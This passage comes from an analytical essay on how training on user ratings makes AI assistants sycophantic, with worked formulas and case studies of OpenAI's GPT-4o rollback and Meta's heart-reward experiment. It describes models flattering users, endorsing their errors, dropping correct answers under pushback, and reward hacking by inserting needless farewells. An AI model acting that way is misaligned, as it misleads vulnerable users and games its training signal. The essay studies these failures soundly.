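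Asking users to rate honesty instead of satisfaction would not fix this by itself, because participants trusted the sycophantic model's integrity more and often called it "objective", "fair" or "honest". The model's endorsement changed how right people felt and how willing they were to make amends, while a warm or human-like style did not. This supports treating an assistant's tone and its judgment separately.

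This experiment, which assigned people to a model at random, is the best evidence here that people reward agreement about their own lives. Its design limits what it can show about flattery. It compared the flattering model with one that disapproved and included no neutral version, so part of the gap may be dislike of criticism. Cheng and colleagues report that they had trouble making a neutral version because people often took neutral replies as approval. A model that comforted Nadia and declined to judge her former partner might well have scored as highly as the flattering model.

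In the live chats, moreover, nobody established who had been at fault. Some participants may have been right, in which case endorsement was accurate and an apology unnecessary. This is less of a problem for the imagined conflicts, because the community had already judged who was at fault, and people rated the sycophantic reply more highly there too.

The experiments also measured intentions after a single encounter. In the preprint of the same title, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025) explain that they chose ambiguous and relatively low-stakes conflicts, partly to spare participants distress. A recent breakup after six years has higher stakes, and no participant had spent months confiding in the model. Attachment might strengthen the preference for agreement, but it might also make a user more willing to hear hard things from a source she trusts.

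### Biases that researchers have proposed but not shown

If people rate agreement highly when the subject is themselves, they may be worse judges of replies to their own messages than a stranger would be. In *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026) conjecture that "author-coupled" labelling, in which the person who wrote a prompt also rates the replies, produces more sycophantic reward models and assistants than labelling by independent raters.

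In Shapira and colleagues' reasoning, users can favor replies that endorse their errors without being vain. Suppose, with invented numbers, that one person in five holds some misconception, and that everybody picks the reply matching their own belief 80% of the time. If a user who holds the misconception asks about it and rates the replies herself, she picks the one that endorses her error 80% of the time. A random stranger would pick it only 32% of the time, with 16% coming from strangers who share the error and 16% from those who choose against their own belief. Shapira and colleagues call this self-agreement. They treat it as separate from a rater's wish to be supportive, which could lead even a stranger to pick the kinder reply. Their paper is mostly about how training amplifies such a bias once it exists, and it does not test the conjecture.

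Two of the results above bear on this question but don't settle it. The large gap on invalid moral claims comes from Chatbot Arena, where people vote on replies to their own prompts, but that dataset differs from the others in too many other ways to attribute the gap to this. The experiments on interpersonal conflict, if anything, suggest the opposite. People rated sycophantic responses 0.46 points higher in quality when the conflict was their own, and 0.64 to 0.90 points higher when it was imagined. This isn't a fair test either, because the own-conflict group had a long chat about an ambiguous case, while the others read one reply about a case in which the person was clearly at fault and were told to answer from that person's point of view.

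A direct test would have users rate two replies to a claim they made, and have strangers rate the same two. Adding a group of strangers who share the user's belief would separate the effect of agreeing with a reply from the effect of being personally involved. The test also needs claims with a known answer. Otherwise, if Nadia preferred the reply that agreed with her and a stranger did not, it might only be because she knew more about her former partner.

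A further proposal concerns the mood of the person rating. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk (2026), in *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data*, suggest that long exposure to distressing material, under pressure and with little support, may change what paid raters reward. They expect strained raters to prefer replies that validate at once and unconditionally, mirror the user's emotion and put off any redirection. If a fraction f of ratings comes from people in that state, and the state raises the chance of choosing such a reply by δ, the average preference becomes:

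p = p_0 + f δ

If a fifth of ratings are affected and the shift is 15 points, an even choice becomes 53 to 47. Collecting more ratings under the same conditions doesn't remove the shift, because it is an average tendency, not random noise. Checking whether raters agree may not reveal it either, since people who work for the same vendor on the same material could shift together. In the paper's illustration, 1,000 raters in groups of 200, with a correlation of 0.1 within each group, provide only as much information as 48 independent raters.

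All of these numbers are illustrative. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk state that they have no direct evidence of such a change in preference raters. Reports of psychological strain come mainly from content moderation and safety labelling, and it is unclear whether the people who do that work also rank replies. The most direct of their five predictions is that a rater will favour unconditional validation more as exposure increases, but only companies have the records to check this. Outsiders can test whether a model is especially validating on prompts about trauma or loneliness but not on neutral ones. A positive result would be hard to interpret, though, because a company might have designed its model to behave that way.

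Their proposal is about employees, but the same arithmetic would apply to users. Nadia rates replies late at night, when she is most upset, and perhaps many others who write about a breakup do too. If distress changes what people reward, pooling their ratings would not remove that effect, however many people rate. A company could check by showing users the same reply on a calmer afternoon and asking them to rate it again.

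## How does a slight preference for agreement become a trait of the model?

Researchers find that raters prefer agreement only slightly, but training pushes the model toward high-scoring replies rather than reproducing raters' choices in proportion. The developer decides how hard to push, so a 55 to 45 preference can become a much larger change in what the model writes.

### From choices to behaviour

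Turning the Bradley–Terry formula round gives the gap between two scores that a reward model will learn if it fits people's choices exactly:

r(A) − r(B) = ln( p / (1 − p) )

Here p is the share of comparisons that A wins and ln is the natural logarithm. A preference of 55 to 45 gives a gap of 0.20, and 90 to 10 gives 2.20.

Reinforcement learning then raises the average score, minus a penalty for drifting from the starting model. If training finds the best possible trade-off, the result has a known form, which Shapira and colleagues take as the basis of their analysis:

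π(y | x) = π_base(y | x) · e^(β r(x, y)) / Z(x)

Here, x is the message and the conversation before it, and y is a possible reply. π_base(y | x) is the probability that the starting model writes y, π(y | x) is the probability after training, and r(x, y) is the reward model's score. β is the optimisation pressure. A larger β weakens the penalty for drift and strengthens the pull toward high scores. Z(x) is the sum of π_base · e^(βr) over all possible replies, and dividing by it makes the new probabilities add up to 1.

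Suppose Nadia asks the model to confirm that her former partner was wholly to blame, and only two replies are possible. One agrees, and the other says that it has heard only one side. The starting model agrees 20% of the time, which is odds of 1 to 4. Dividing the formula for one reply by the formula for the other removes Z and leaves:

odds of agreeing after training = odds before × ( p / (1 − p) )^β

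If raters prefer agreement 55 to 45 and β is 5, the odds of agreement grow by a factor of (0.55 / 0.45)^5, or about 2.7. The model now agrees about 41% of the time, twice as often as before, even though raters were close to indifferent. It would agree 23% of the time with β at 1 and 93% with β at 20.

The result also depends on how often the model agreed to begin with. With β at 5, the same raters would raise an agreement rate of 1% to only 2.7%, but a rate of 50% to 73%.

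### When agreement rises

Shapira and colleagues prove a version of this for any number of replies. Let A be 1 if a reply endorses the user's stance and 0 if it doesn't. Then:

change in the rate of agreement = Cov(A, e^(βr)) / Z(x)

Cov is the covariance across the starting model's replies, which is positive when two quantities tend to be high together. Agreement therefore rises exactly when agreeing replies tend to have a higher exponentiated score. When optimisation is weak, e^(βr) is roughly 1 + βr, so agreement rises if agreeing replies have a higher average score than the others.

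Under stronger optimisation, the average score can mislead, because the exponential gives the highest scores extra weight. If every agreeing reply scores 1, nine in ten candid replies score 0, and one in ten is so well put that it scores 3, candid replies average only 0.3, so at a β of 0.5 agreement rises from 20% to 23%. At a β of 2, the rare excellent replies outweigh the rest, and agreement falls to about 4%. Rare but very charming flattery could similarly make agreement more common even if candid replies scored higher on average.

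The bias is toward whatever stance the user signals, so the same model would favour Nadia's former partner if he wrote to it. Collecting ratings from both sides of many disputes therefore doesn't cancel the bias. A reward model can learn from such data that agreement is good in itself and apply that lesson to messages nobody has rated, which turns a preference in some comparisons into a general trait.

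### Testing the prediction

To test whether real reward models favor agreement, Shapira and colleagues added a user's mistaken guess to factual questions, for example that muscle turns into fat without exercise. In other prompts, the user challenged the model's first answer. For each prompt, a model wrote 64 replies after being told to support the user and 64 after being told to be accurate. Public reward models, trained on human comparisons, then scored all 128.

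The agreeing replies had the higher average score on roughly 30 to 40% of prompts, and corrections scored higher on the rest. The share was similar for three reward models ranging from about 0.4 to 7 billion parameters, so the larger ones were no better.

The next test used best-of-N selection, in which a model writes N replies and the system keeps the one with the highest score. No weights change, but a larger N has the same role as a larger β. Only the ranking of the scores matters, however small the gap between them. In Nadia's two-reply case, if agreement scores even slightly higher, the system sends an agreeing reply whenever the model writes at least one, which happens 59% of the time with four attempts and 97% with sixteen. Real replies also differ in quality, so the scores overlap and the effect is weaker.

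On prompts where the reward model favored agreement, the replies it selected became more sycophantic as the number of candidates grew. On other prompts, they became less sycophantic. The model that wrote the replies also became more sycophantic after reinforcement learning.

I would read this as good support for the mechanism and weak evidence about its size.

The same reward model sorted the prompts and picked the replies, so the test mainly shows that a preference measured on replies one model was instructed to write carries over to another model's ordinary replies. The supportive and accurate replies also came from different instructions and may differ in tone, in which case part of the preference is for an encouraging style. The questions were mostly factual ones with known answers, which are very different from questions about a breakup.

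### What full training runs add

Studies that follow a model through its whole training have mixed results. In the three small open models that Yang and colleagues tested, most of the sycophancy was present before preference training. That fits the formula, which multiplies the odds left by earlier stages, but it also means raters' preferences explain only part of the final level of sycophancy.

Yao, Parihar and colleagues (2026), in *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models*, compared 13 versions of models from five families and found two sycophantic behaviours that arise at different stages of training. Every model that had only been pretrained already deferred to claims in the user's question. Giving up a correct answer when the user objects was largely absent in those models but appeared in every later version. Preference training made this second behaviour less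 frequent in the Tülu 3 family and more frequent in OLMo 2. *The Development of Sycophancy in Language Models* (2026) also found that the decisive stage varies between families.

A model can become more agreeable even when the preferred replies in its training data are no more agreeable than the rejected ones. Blank, Ying and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization*, studied OLMo 3, whose preference training used pairs of replies written by other models. During that training, the share of correct answers it abandoned under pushback rose from 12% to 32%. Yet an AI judge found agreement in 5.9% of the preferred replies and 6.4% of the rejected ones. When only one reply in a pair endorsed a user's false premise, that reply was the preferred one 10.6% of the time.

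The cause seems to be who wrote the replies. In about half of the pairs, a large model wrote the preferred reply and a small model the rejected one, and the large model was 22.5 times as likely to give way under pushback. Training on those pairs alone produced a rate of 35%, and swapping the labels lowered it to 0.6%. OLMo 3 had picked up a difference between the two models from text that barely showed it. The effect also appeared with Kahneman-Tversky Optimization, which can learn from a thumbs up or down. So if users reward a more capable but more sycophantic model for its better writing, training on their ratings might spread its sycophancy too, although Blank and colleagues didn't test ratings from users.

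### Mixing attached and detached users

The 55 to 45 preference treated all raters as one group. Suppose instead that detached users prefer the candid reply 55 to 45, while attached users prefer agreement 90 to 10. If attached users give a share s of the ratings on messages like Nadia's, agreement wins this share of the pooled comparisons:

p = 0.45 (1 − s) + 0.90 s

The table applies the earlier formula, with the starting model again agreeing 20% of the time and β at 5.

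| Attached users' share of ratings | Comparisons that agreement wins | How often the trained model agrees |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0% | 45% | 8% |
| 10% | 49.5% | 18% |
| One ninth (11.1%) | 50% | 20%, as before training |
| 30% | 58.5% | 58% |
| 50% | 67.5% | 91% |

Everyone gets the same model, so attached users' ratings also affect the answers detached users get. When attached users supply 30% of the ratings, the model agrees 58% of the time with a detached user who would rather be corrected.

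If the reward model can distinguish the two groups, it learns a separate gap for each. The trained model then agrees with attached users over 99.9% of the time and with everyone else about 8% of the time. The average over all users could seem acceptable even though Nadia almost never got a candid reply.

These numbers are invented, and the calculation assumes two possible replies, unlimited ratings, a reward model that fits those ratings exactly and training that reaches the optimum. It treats feedback as comparisons, although Nadia sees one reply at a time, and it ignores the rewards for accuracy or safety that a company would normally add. It also holds preferences fixed, although months of agreement might change what Nadia wants to hear. The exact percentages therefore mean little, but the calculation shows what the outcome depends on.

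One factor is who chooses to rate. If 2% of the people who send such messages are attached, they supply one ninth of the ratings, the break-even share, once they rate about six times as often as the others. This is plausible, since hearts were rare in Meta's data and clustered in AI bonding. Attached users may also send more such messages, which would raise their share further.

The share of ratings that attached users need to break even also depends on how consistently they choose agreement. If they preferred it only 60 to 40, they would need to supply a third of the ratings.

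The last factor is what the reward model receives as input. Nadia doesn't have to be labeled as attached if her messages make it clear. Meta's heart classifier also received the earlier conversation, which could easily contain a declaration of love. Experiments like those Williams and colleagues ran can test whether training exploits such cues. In this simple model, at least, hiding the cues protects attached users from their own preferences but exposes everyone else to some of the flattery those preferences produce.

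### A voting rule nobody chose

Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, use the term "hidden context" for anything that affects people's ratings but is missing from the reward model's input. Nadia's attachment and the hour at which she rates can both be hidden context. They proved that a reward model fitted to pooled comparisons ranks replies by Borda count, a voting rule that scores each reply by the average probability that it beats another candidate.

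Halpern, Micha and colleagues (2026), in *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives*, give a short proof. At the best fit, each reply's predicted average win rate must equal its actual one:

Borda(y) = average over z of P(y beats z) = average over z of σ( r(y) − r(z) )

Here z stands for the replies that y could be compared with. The right-hand side rises with r(y), so a reply with a higher Borda count must have a higher score. The result assumes ample data and a reward model that can give each reply any score. Real reward models are more constrained, and Halpern and colleagues describe cases where a constrained model puts two replies in the wrong order even though every rater agrees on which is better.

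With two candidates, the Borda count follows the majority of ratings, which is why the break-even point above is 50%. With three, it can depart from the majority. Suppose the model can flatter Nadia, be candid, or evade the question by remarking that it all sounds very hard. Of the raters, 55% rank the replies candid, evasive, flattering, and 45% rank them evasive, flattering, candid. The candid reply beats each of the others 55% of the time, so its Borda count is 55%. The evasive reply beats the candid one 45% of the time and the flattering one every time, so its Borda count is the average, 72.5%. The evasive reply gets the highest score, even though most raters prefer the candid one.

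If the model had never produced the flattering reply, the candid one would have won. The outcome depends on which replies the model happens to generate, and even on how many near-copies of each. Halpern and colleagues explain that the rule favours broad acceptability over strong support, and critics have long complained that this helps bland options.

It also gives people a reason to misreport their preferences. If the 55% pretended to prefer flattery to evasion, the evasive reply's count would drop to 45% and the candid reply would win. Few users know enough about training to try this, but an organised group might. *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment* (2026) studies rules that would remove the incentive, and its main example is letting one randomly drawn person decide.

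Pooling feedback also doesn't measure how much is at stake for each person. In an example from Siththaranjan and colleagues, a college-admissions chatbot learns from students, most of whom are well off and would rather not read about a grant for low-income families. Training makes the chatbot mention the grant less, which is a small convenience for most students but a serious loss for those who need the money.

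Pooling users' choices discounts attached users' strong preferences in the same way. If a developer could average each person's own score gap instead, a 10% share of attached users would bring agreement to 23%, not 18%. Here the discounting favours candour, but it would equally discount the verdict of a user whom flattery had badly hurt. Siththaranjan and colleagues accept that giving more weight to extreme preferences could be dangerous.

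One comparison from each person can't show how strongly people feel. An even split could mean that everyone is indifferent or that two camps feel strongly in opposite directions. Halpern and colleagues report that, under some assumptions, two comparisons from each person are enough to tell these cases apart, but the developer has to know that both came from the same person. Removing user IDs before training, as Anthropic does, protects privacy but makes it harder to link a person's comparisons.

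Hidden context has measurable effects in real data. HH-RLHF combines comparisons about helpfulness with comparisons about harmlessness, and an ordinary reward model is trained on them without labels for the type. Siththaranjan and colleagues tested reward models on prompts designed to trick an assistant into giving harmful answers. A model trained only on the harmlessness data scored the harmful answer higher 3.7% of the time, and one trained on both kinds did so 25.1% of the time. In one version of a reward model that predicts a range of scores for each reply, the share of variation that the text could explain was 0.77 or higher for each half of the data but 0.53 for the mixture. A company could check whether this share is similarly low for users' ratings of personal advice, which would suggest that something unrecorded, such as attachment, was affecting the ratings.

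### When pooling favours candour

Pooling helps when most ratings on a given kind of message come from people who want the correction. If attached users gave 10% of the ratings, other users' ratings would lead the assistant to agree with Nadia less often than it did before training, and far less often than a model that had learned her group's preferences separately.

Some evidence suggests that post-training can protect models against sycophancy. In *Consistency Training Can Entrench Misalignment* (2026), a further round of training intended to make models' answers more consistent raised sycophancy by about 20 points in the pretrained Llama 3.1 models but had almost no net effect on the versions that were already post-trained. However, selecting answers with a public reward model amplified sycophancy in the same study, so the benefit depends on which preferences the reward model has learned.

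The protection that a detached majority provides is also easy to lose, because someone who gets a sensible answer and moves on has little reason to rate it. If enough detached users stop rating, attached users' share of the ratings could climb from 10% to 30%, and agreement would rise from 18% to 58% without anyone changing their mind about which reply is better. A company could prevent this by controlling how much weight each group's ratings carry or, as Shapira and colleagues propose, by subtracting a penalty for agreement from the reward.

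## What happened when companies trained on users' reactions?

Chai Research, whose app lets people talk to chatbots that play friends, mentors or fictional characters, published an early test of this kind of training on live users. In *Rewarding Chatbots for Real-World Engagement with Millions of Users*, Irvine, Boubert and colleagues (2023) trained reward models on what people did after each reply. One label counted a reply as good if the user kept talking, and another if the user did not press the button for a different answer. For every message, the app then generated four candidate replies and sent the one that the reward model scored highest. This method, called best-of-N selection, left the chatbot's own weights unchanged.

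After thirty days, 30.3% more new users were still active with a reward model that combined both labels than with no reward model. The "kept talking" label alone lengthened conversations most, by 23.6%, but raised retention by only 12.1%. The "no new answer" label alone lengthened conversations by only 3.6% but raised retention by 24.7%. Which chatbot is more engaging can therefore depend on how engagement is measured. Star ratings did little to distinguish good replies from excellent ones, because 84.3% of rated messages had the maximum of four stars. None of these measures shows whether users were better off for coming back.

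### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

OpenAI's case is much better known and involved new weights for a model that hundreds of millions of people used. Users' reactions were already part of that model's training. OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* (29 April 2025) describes thumbs-up and thumbs-down feedback as one way the company taught its models to apply its principles. A Wall Street Journal article by Sam Schechner and colleagues, reposted by Low (2025) in *As Google Gains In AI, OpenAI Is Racing To Fend It Off*, describes a method that OpenAI staff called "local user preference optimization". ChatGPT showed users pairs of replies millions of times a day, and OpenAI trained on their choices.

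People who worked on GPT-4o told the Journal that early versions trained heavily this way improved little on internal tests of science and reasoning but did far better than expected on LM Arena, the public voting site that grew out of Chatbot Arena. Bhattacharjee and colleagues found that Chatbot Arena voters favoured agreement with invalid moral claims by 23 points, so a high score there is weak evidence of good judgment. Some staff warned that relying too much on such signals could make the model unsafe.

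OpenAI's April update combined several changes, including better use of user feedback, improved memory and fresher data. It also added another reward signal based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down data. OpenAI often tests such changes separately before combining them in one model, and each of these had looked beneficial on its own.

The combined model generally did well in offline evaluations, including those of behaviour, and users liked it in a small A/B test. *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality* (Hill and Valentino-DeVries, 2025) drew on interviews with more than 40 current and former employees. Four of them said that users preferred this version's replies and were more likely to come back to it daily. Some expert testers thought the model felt slightly off, but OpenAI had no release test for sycophancy to check this impression, although its researchers were already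 working on related problems such as emotional reliance.

Accounts differ on how specific the warning was. OpenAI writes that its hands-on testing did not explicitly flag sycophancy, and that some testers were more concerned about tone and style. Three employees told Hill and Valentino-DeVries that the team responsible for ChatGPT's tone had opened a Slack channel before launch to discuss the version's sycophancy. Both accounts could be true if the discussion never became a formal finding. OpenAI accepts that it was wrong to put users' approval ahead of its testers' doubts.

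The rollout began on Thursday 24 April and finished the next day. By Sunday OpenAI could see that the model was not behaving as intended. That night it changed the system prompt, the standing instructions given to the model before each conversation, and on Monday it began restoring the previous version. OpenAI says that besides flattering users, the withdrawn model validated doubts, fuelled anger, urged impulsive actions and reinforced negative emotions.

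### What OpenAI established about the cause

OpenAI established that the new version was noticeably more sycophantic, that its training included an additional signal from users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and that the company's tests missed the problem. It is less certain how the training produced the behaviour. Its "early assessment" is that each of the changes may have contributed, and it believes that together they weakened the primary reward signal, which had been holding sycophancy in check. It adds that user feedback can favour agreeable replies and so "likely" amplified the shift.

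A new reward can weaken an old one even if the old one stays exactly as it was. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the primary reward puts a candid reply to Nadia 0.4 points ahead of an agreeing one, while a thumbs reward puts the agreeing reply 1 point ahead. If the thumbs reward has weight w, the agreeing reply's total lead is:

lead of agreement = w × 1 − 0.4

Assume as before that the starting model agrees 20% of the time and that β, the optimisation pressure, is 5. With no thumbs reward, training lowers agreement to about 3%. With w at 0.2, the candid reply still has the higher total reward, and the model agrees about 8% of the time. With w at 0.5, the agreeing reply has the higher total, and the rate rises to about 29%. Nobody has instructed the model to be less candid, and the primary reward still scores the candid reply higher by the same margin.

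This makes OpenAI's explanation plausible, but the evidence for it is thin. Neither of its two posts describes testing the changes by removing them one at a time, and the rollback removed them all together. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that teams inside the company concluded more firmly that training had put too much weight on exchanges users liked. They also report that the version OpenAI restored, from late March, was itself one of the updates that its chief executive, Sam Altman, described as too sycophantic, so some of the problem predated the April changes. Earlier training on users' choices could have caused that part, but so could supervised fine-tuning, to which Yang and colleagues traced most of the sycophancy in small open models.

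OpenAI had also seen cases in which a user's stored memories made sycophancy worse, but it had no evidence that memory broadly increased it.

OpenAI said that the update had relied too much on short-term feedback, and that it would now weight long-term satisfaction heavily. Three days later, it promised to treat behaviour problems such as sycophancy as grounds for blocking a release, even when A/B results look good. It also said it would add sycophancy evaluations to its release process, give hands-on testing more weight, and offer some users an optional early trial. Weighting long-term satisfaction is an improvement if people come to regret flattery, but it helps less with someone who has grown certain and grateful after months of agreement from the model.

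### Why the user tests looked good

The A/B test and the added training signal both relied on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, so the test couldn't reveal that the model had become too good at winning approval. Users in the test may also have had less chance to notice. A warm reply about a business idea is pleasant, and it becomes suspicious when a user learns that the same model told someone else a "soggy cereal cafe" has potential. After the full release, users could compare such replies in public.

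People also change what they write to a model as they get used to it. *When Both Sides Adapt* (2026) treats this as a problem for A/B tests in general. It also describes a form of reward hacking, which means raising a score without the improvement it was supposed to measure. In this form, the model leads users toward messages it already handles well, for instance by offering an easy follow-up task, without getting better at answering any particular message. An assistant could earn more thumbs-ups this way by drawing Nadia into further talk about her grievance, because more of her messages would be ones where agreement pleases her.

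Users exposed the flattery. Hill and Valentino-DeVries write that OpenAI's most vocal users complained right away. Those complaints were also feedback, but unlike a thumbs up, they could describe what was wrong with the model, and they did.

### Meta's experiment with hearts

Han and colleagues at Meta ran a much cleaner experiment. They trained three versions of a 70-billion-parameter Llama 3 model that differed only in the weight given to the heart reward. They randomly assigned users of the Meta AI chatbot to one of the three, and each version received at least a million messages.

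| Result | Weight 0 | Weight 0.1 | Weight 0.3 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Hearts per million replies | About 1,000 | About 1,097 | About 1,280 |
| Change in heart rate | – | +9.7% | +28% |
| Average helpfulness score | 1.53 | 1.46 | 1.28 |
| Safety violations on test prompts | 11.4% | 12.8% | 12.7% |
| False refusals on test prompts | 14.9% | 13.8% | 14.6% |
| Replies containing "bye" | 0.72% | 2.0% | 2.8% |

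Users left more hearts, as intended. At the higher weight, they left one extra heart in about 3,600 replies, which is a small change but too large to attribute to chance. The result for the lower weight is less certain. Its 95% confidence interval runs from a gain of about 0.7% to one of 18.7%, and even that is probably too narrow. The calculation treats every message as independent, although Meta assigned whole users to each version and one user can leave many hearts.

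Han and colleagues report that helpfulness fell by 4% with the lower weight and 16% with the higher. These percentages are hard to interpret because the scores have no natural zero, so only the gaps between them are meaningful. By the Bradley–Terry formula, a gap of 0.25 implies that annotators would prefer the original model's reply to the most heart-driven model's reply about 56% of the time. For the lower weight, the figure is about 52%. The loss is real but moderate. It comes from a reward model's estimate of what annotators would choose, so it does not measure whether anyone received worse help.

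The paper's introduction describes the 28% gain as compatible with maintaining helpfulness and safety. The detailed results don't support that very well, since the version with that gain also had the largest drop in helpfulness and visible reward hacking. Han and colleagues prefer the version with the lower weight.

### Goodbyes and missing questions

The assistant hacked the reward model by saying goodbye. People tend to leave a heart at the end of a conversation, so messages containing "bye" in the training data were twice as likely as the average message to have received one, and the reward model learned this association. In one example from the version driven most by hearts, a user types gibberish several times, and the assistant answers each message with another farewell. In another reply that the reward model scored highly, the assistant responds to a user's opening greeting by saying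 it was nice chatting.

Both heart-trained versions also asked about half as many follow-up questions as the original. Han and colleagues describe a user who says the day is going badly. The original model offers to listen and asks what is on the user's mind. The reply with the higher heart score also offers to listen, but it adds that tough times are temporary, lists sources of support, and doesn't end with a question. Some people would welcome that, but the missing question matters more for Nadia, because asking what her former partner would say is one of the few ways an assistant can learn about the side it hasn't heard.

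Chai's labels favored the opposite behavior. Selecting a model for continued conversation rewards it for keeping Nadia talking at midnight, while training it on hearts rewards it for telling her she is loved and wishing her good night. The second might be better for her sleep, but neither signal depends on whether ending the conversation was the right thing to do, so switching from one to the other may only replace one bad habit with another.

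The heart predictor was also biased against justified refusals, because users rarely reward a refusal. Meta's team tried to filter the examples that caused this bias out of the training data, but that helped only marginally, and they relied on the separate safety reward to offset it. Because the predictor was weak on facts, Han and colleagues considered it useful mainly for tone and style.

Among the ten most common uses, hearts increased most in role-playing, relationship support, and casual chat and companionship. Hearts had clustered in similar conversations before the experiment, so the training worked best on the kinds of conversations its data came from. Attached users are also most likely to appear in these conversations. But the team sorted messages by topic and did not identify attached users, so the extra hearts could have come from them, from casual users who liked a more cheerful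 character, or from both.

### A change of tone or of values?

There is good evidence that the tone changed. An automatic sentiment classifier rated the heart-trained replies as more positive, and the researchers noticed more cheerfulness and exclamation marks when they read them. Average length changed by at most 2%, so longer answers don't explain the extra hearts. The model had also learned to exploit the signal, since it added farewells, which are associated with hearts, in places where they made no sense.

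None of this shows that users were harmed, because the experiment counted reactions and did not track how users were doing, whether they acted on bad advice, or whether they saw less of their friends. An early goodbye is annoying, but much less serious than the injuries people have attributed to GPT-4o.

A bubblier model might still tell Nadia that it has heard only one side, so a change in tone doesn't by itself show a change in values. Testing for a shift in values would require conversations in which comfort and candour conflict, and Han and colleagues don't report any such test.

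The closest thing to a sign of changed priorities is the rise in safety violations from 11.4% to 12.8%. In these cases the user's wishes conflict with the model's rules, and the versions trained on hearts followed the user's wishes over the rules slightly more often. But the rate did not rise further when the weight on hearts tripled, as one would expect if hearts were steadily pushing the model toward violations. Han and colleagues suggest another cause, that effort spent raising one reward leaves less for the others.

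Hearts could still have affected the model's values, because Meta paired each reward with its own set of prompts. The heart reward scored replies to ordinary messages from real users, the safety reward scored replies to adversarial ones, and the helpfulness reward had its own prompts. A message like Nadia's could have ended up in the set where only hearts counted. In that case, any protection for her would have come from what the model learned on other prompts and from the penalty for drifting from the starting model. To address the farewells, Han and colleagues propose counting the heart reward only when a reply already has a high helpfulness score. The same rule might also limit flattery, provided that the helpfulness raters did not reward it themselves.

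### How the two cases fit together

OpenAI's post-mortems leave open whether adding a reaction reward is enough by itself to alter a deployed model in unintended ways. Meta's experiment shows that it is, because it changed only that reward's weight and kept the rest of the recipe fixed. Unlike Meta's experiment, OpenAI's case involved a released model that plainly failed to be candid, but it had several possible causes mixed together. Meta's result makes it only somewhat more likely that thumbs feedback made GPT-4o sycophantic, because hearts and thumbs are different signals and the companies used different models and recipes. The behavior also differed. Meta's model exploited the reward by saying goodbye too often, whereas employees described OpenAI's model as too eager to keep the conversation going.

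Both companies noticed trouble by having people read the replies. Every number Meta had designed to track hearts improved, as did the results of OpenAI's A/B test. But readers can miss problems too. At the lower weight, Meta's reviewers saw no hacking, although the share of replies containing "bye" had almost tripled. Someone reading a few hundred conversations would hardly notice a habit that appears in one reply out of fifty, and a reply that endorses a one-sided story is much harder to spot than one with a misplaced "bye".

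### How companies have used reactions since

In *What we're optimizing ChatGPT for*, a post from August 2025, OpenAI wrote that it had changed how it uses feedback and was working on measures of long-term usefulness. It said it also still tracks whether people return daily, weekly or monthly, as a sign that ChatGPT is useful enough to come back to. Nadia's nightly visits would count in ChatGPT's favour under that measure.

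Competition soon led the company to turn back to users' reactions. In December 2025, Altman told employees to improve ChatGPT through "better use of user signals" and to aim for the top of LM Arena, according to the Journal article that Low reposted. OpenAI told the newspaper that it had adjusted its training to stop such signals from becoming too powerful, and that it balances them against expert review and extensive testing. This policy is reasonable, but outsiders cannot judge it without knowing how much weight each factor gets, which OpenAI did not tell the newspaper.

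Users' attachment has also influenced newer models more directly. OpenAI said it considered feedback from people who preferred GPT-4o's warmth when it developed GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2 (Fortune, 2026). At the time of the report, the company was retiring GPT-4o despite some users' protests. It also let people choose a base style such as "friendly" and adjust how warm the chatbot is. If such a setting changes only the tone of replies, it gives attached users the warmth they asked for without training everyone's model to agree with them.

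Meta's researchers have become more cautious about this kind of reward. In a small study, Nie and colleagues found that predictions of a thumbs up or of a continued conversation agreed well with their ordinary reward model, but they judged these predictors unsuitable as direct rewards in reinforcement learning, partly because an experiment with one version had failed. Users tend to give a thumbs up to a concrete answer but not to the clarifying question before it, so the predictor learned to score wordy answers above questions. Users also tend to rate at the end of a conversation, where pleasantries are common, so the predictor again rewarded flattery.

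The predictors have two further biases that matter in Nadia's case. The ratio of positive to negative ratings differs between uses such as romantic role-play and image generation, so a predictor can be accurate by recognising the kind of conversation without judging the reply. Predictors also give too much weight to how satisfied the user seemed in earlier turns, so if Nadia arrives grateful, the next reply may score well whatever it contains. Nie and colleagues now use the predictors only as an extra score for ranking candidate replies, which reduces the influence of users' reactions but does not remove it.

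Developers can also predict more than one reaction. *Optimizing Sparse Outcomes Through Dense Behavioral Signals via Value-Guided Preference Distillation* (2026) builds on Meta's heart experiment but replaces the single heart with a set of user behaviours over several time spans. A developer can then see which of these behaviours a suspicious model habit increases, and can reward some and penalise others. This would help catch farewells that earn hearts at first but put people off a week later. It would help less if flattery increased all the behaviours, as it might with a user who loves the replies and comes back each evening.

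Offering different styles to different users carries its own risk, because a style rewarded in one setting can spread to others. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) traces a habit of mentioning goblins and gremlins to a reward for ChatGPT's optional "Nerdy" personality. That personality produced 2.5% of all replies but two thirds of the mentions of goblins. OpenAI applied the reward only when the personality was switched on, but as the creatures became more common during training with the Nerdy instructions, they also became more common without them, by nearly the same proportion. The habit probably spread in part because OpenAI reused replies containing the creatures as examples for later supervised fine-tuning.

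OpenAI's staff designed that reward, and it did not use ratings from users. The same mechanism would work equally well for a habit that users reward. If heart reactions in late-night conversations taught a model to reassure people too readily, a company could not assume that the habit would stay in those conversations, even if it had applied the reward only there.

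## Can training on feedback single out dependent users?

The goblin habit spread from one personality to all of ChatGPT. A habit can also appear only with the users who reward it, so that most people, including most testers, never see it. Williams and colleagues showed in 2024 that training on feedback can produce such a habit, in an early demonstration that used a small model and simulated users.

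### Training on simulated thumbs

The researchers started from Llama-3-8B-Instruct, an eight-billion-parameter Meta model that had already had safety training. Another model wrote about 128,000 opening situations in which a user wants help or advice. In each round, Llama answered a fresh batch, and a language model playing the user rated each reply from 1 to 10. The simulated users were bad at giving only an occasional thumbs up or down when asked, so the researchers derived these from the ratings. They counted the top-rated sixteenth of conversations as thumbs up and the bottom sixteenth as thumbs down, then used Kahneman-Tversky Optimization to update the model before the next round. They stopped when ratings levelled off.

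| Setting | What the simulated user wants | Mean rating before | Mean rating after | What the model learned to do |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
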